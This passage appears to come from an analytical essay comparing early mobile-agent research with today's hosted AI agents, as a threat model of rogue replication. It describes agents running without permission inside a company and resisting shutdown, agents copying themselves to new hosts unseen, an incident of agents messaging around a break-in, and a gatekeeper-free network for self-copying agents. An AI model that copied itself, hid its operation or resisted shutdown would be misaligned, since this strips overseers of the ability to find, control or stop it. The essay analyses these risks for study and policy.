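METR has since examined a narrower case, in which agents run without permission inside an AI company's own systems. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that agents available in February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR warned that this could change quickly. The finding is reassuring about a company already searching its own machines, but it is much weaker evidence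 about copies spread among thousands of owners, or about a company that has not noticed anything. A few months later, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before anyone connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### New hosts for AI agents

Many companies now run other people's AI agents as a business. A customer can keep an agent on a rented server, or use a service such as ChatGPT agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. These companies resemble the willing hosts that mobile agent researchers hoped for, and several of the old obstacles have shrunk or disappeared:

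| Obstacle for mobile agents | Position of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Every host needed special software | A harness runs on ordinary operating systems, and a capable model can install what is missing |
| Agents and hosts had no common language | A model can read web pages and instructions written for people |
| Hosts gained little by admitting agents | Hosts charge for running them |
| It was unclear whose identity to check | The host usually knows which account is paying, but not always who is using it |
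| A host could alter an agent or read its secrets | This is still true on most machines |

The researchers who met in 2000 foresaw part of this. Kotz and colleagues report that one participant suggested software companies would install their programs on a service provider's computers, where customers would use them over the Internet. Another thought that providers might let outsiders run only very simple code, such as programs without loops. Today's cloud companies allow far more, giving each customer a whole virtual machine.

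Most of these agents still do not move between hosts as Telescript's did. The customer chooses a host, and the agent stays there and contacts other companies' websites remotely. This is closer to the simpler forms of mobile code that Carzaniga and colleagues saw succeeding. It is also easier to control, because the host has a contract with a known account holder, can limit what the agent uses, and can end the agreement. But if an agent copies itself to a second host, the first host may have no right to know about it, and the second may see only a new customer.

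Some projects aim to remove that control on purpose. In early 2026, a project called Moltbunker advertised an encrypted network on which AI agents could start and copy themselves without a central gatekeeper. It may have been a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version would provide many hosts, run by strangers, that had agreed in advance to accept any agent, which mobile agents never had. An authority that wanted to remove an agent would have to persuade or compel each machine's owner individually. The owners could still turn their machines off, but they would have joined knowing that they could not see what they were running.
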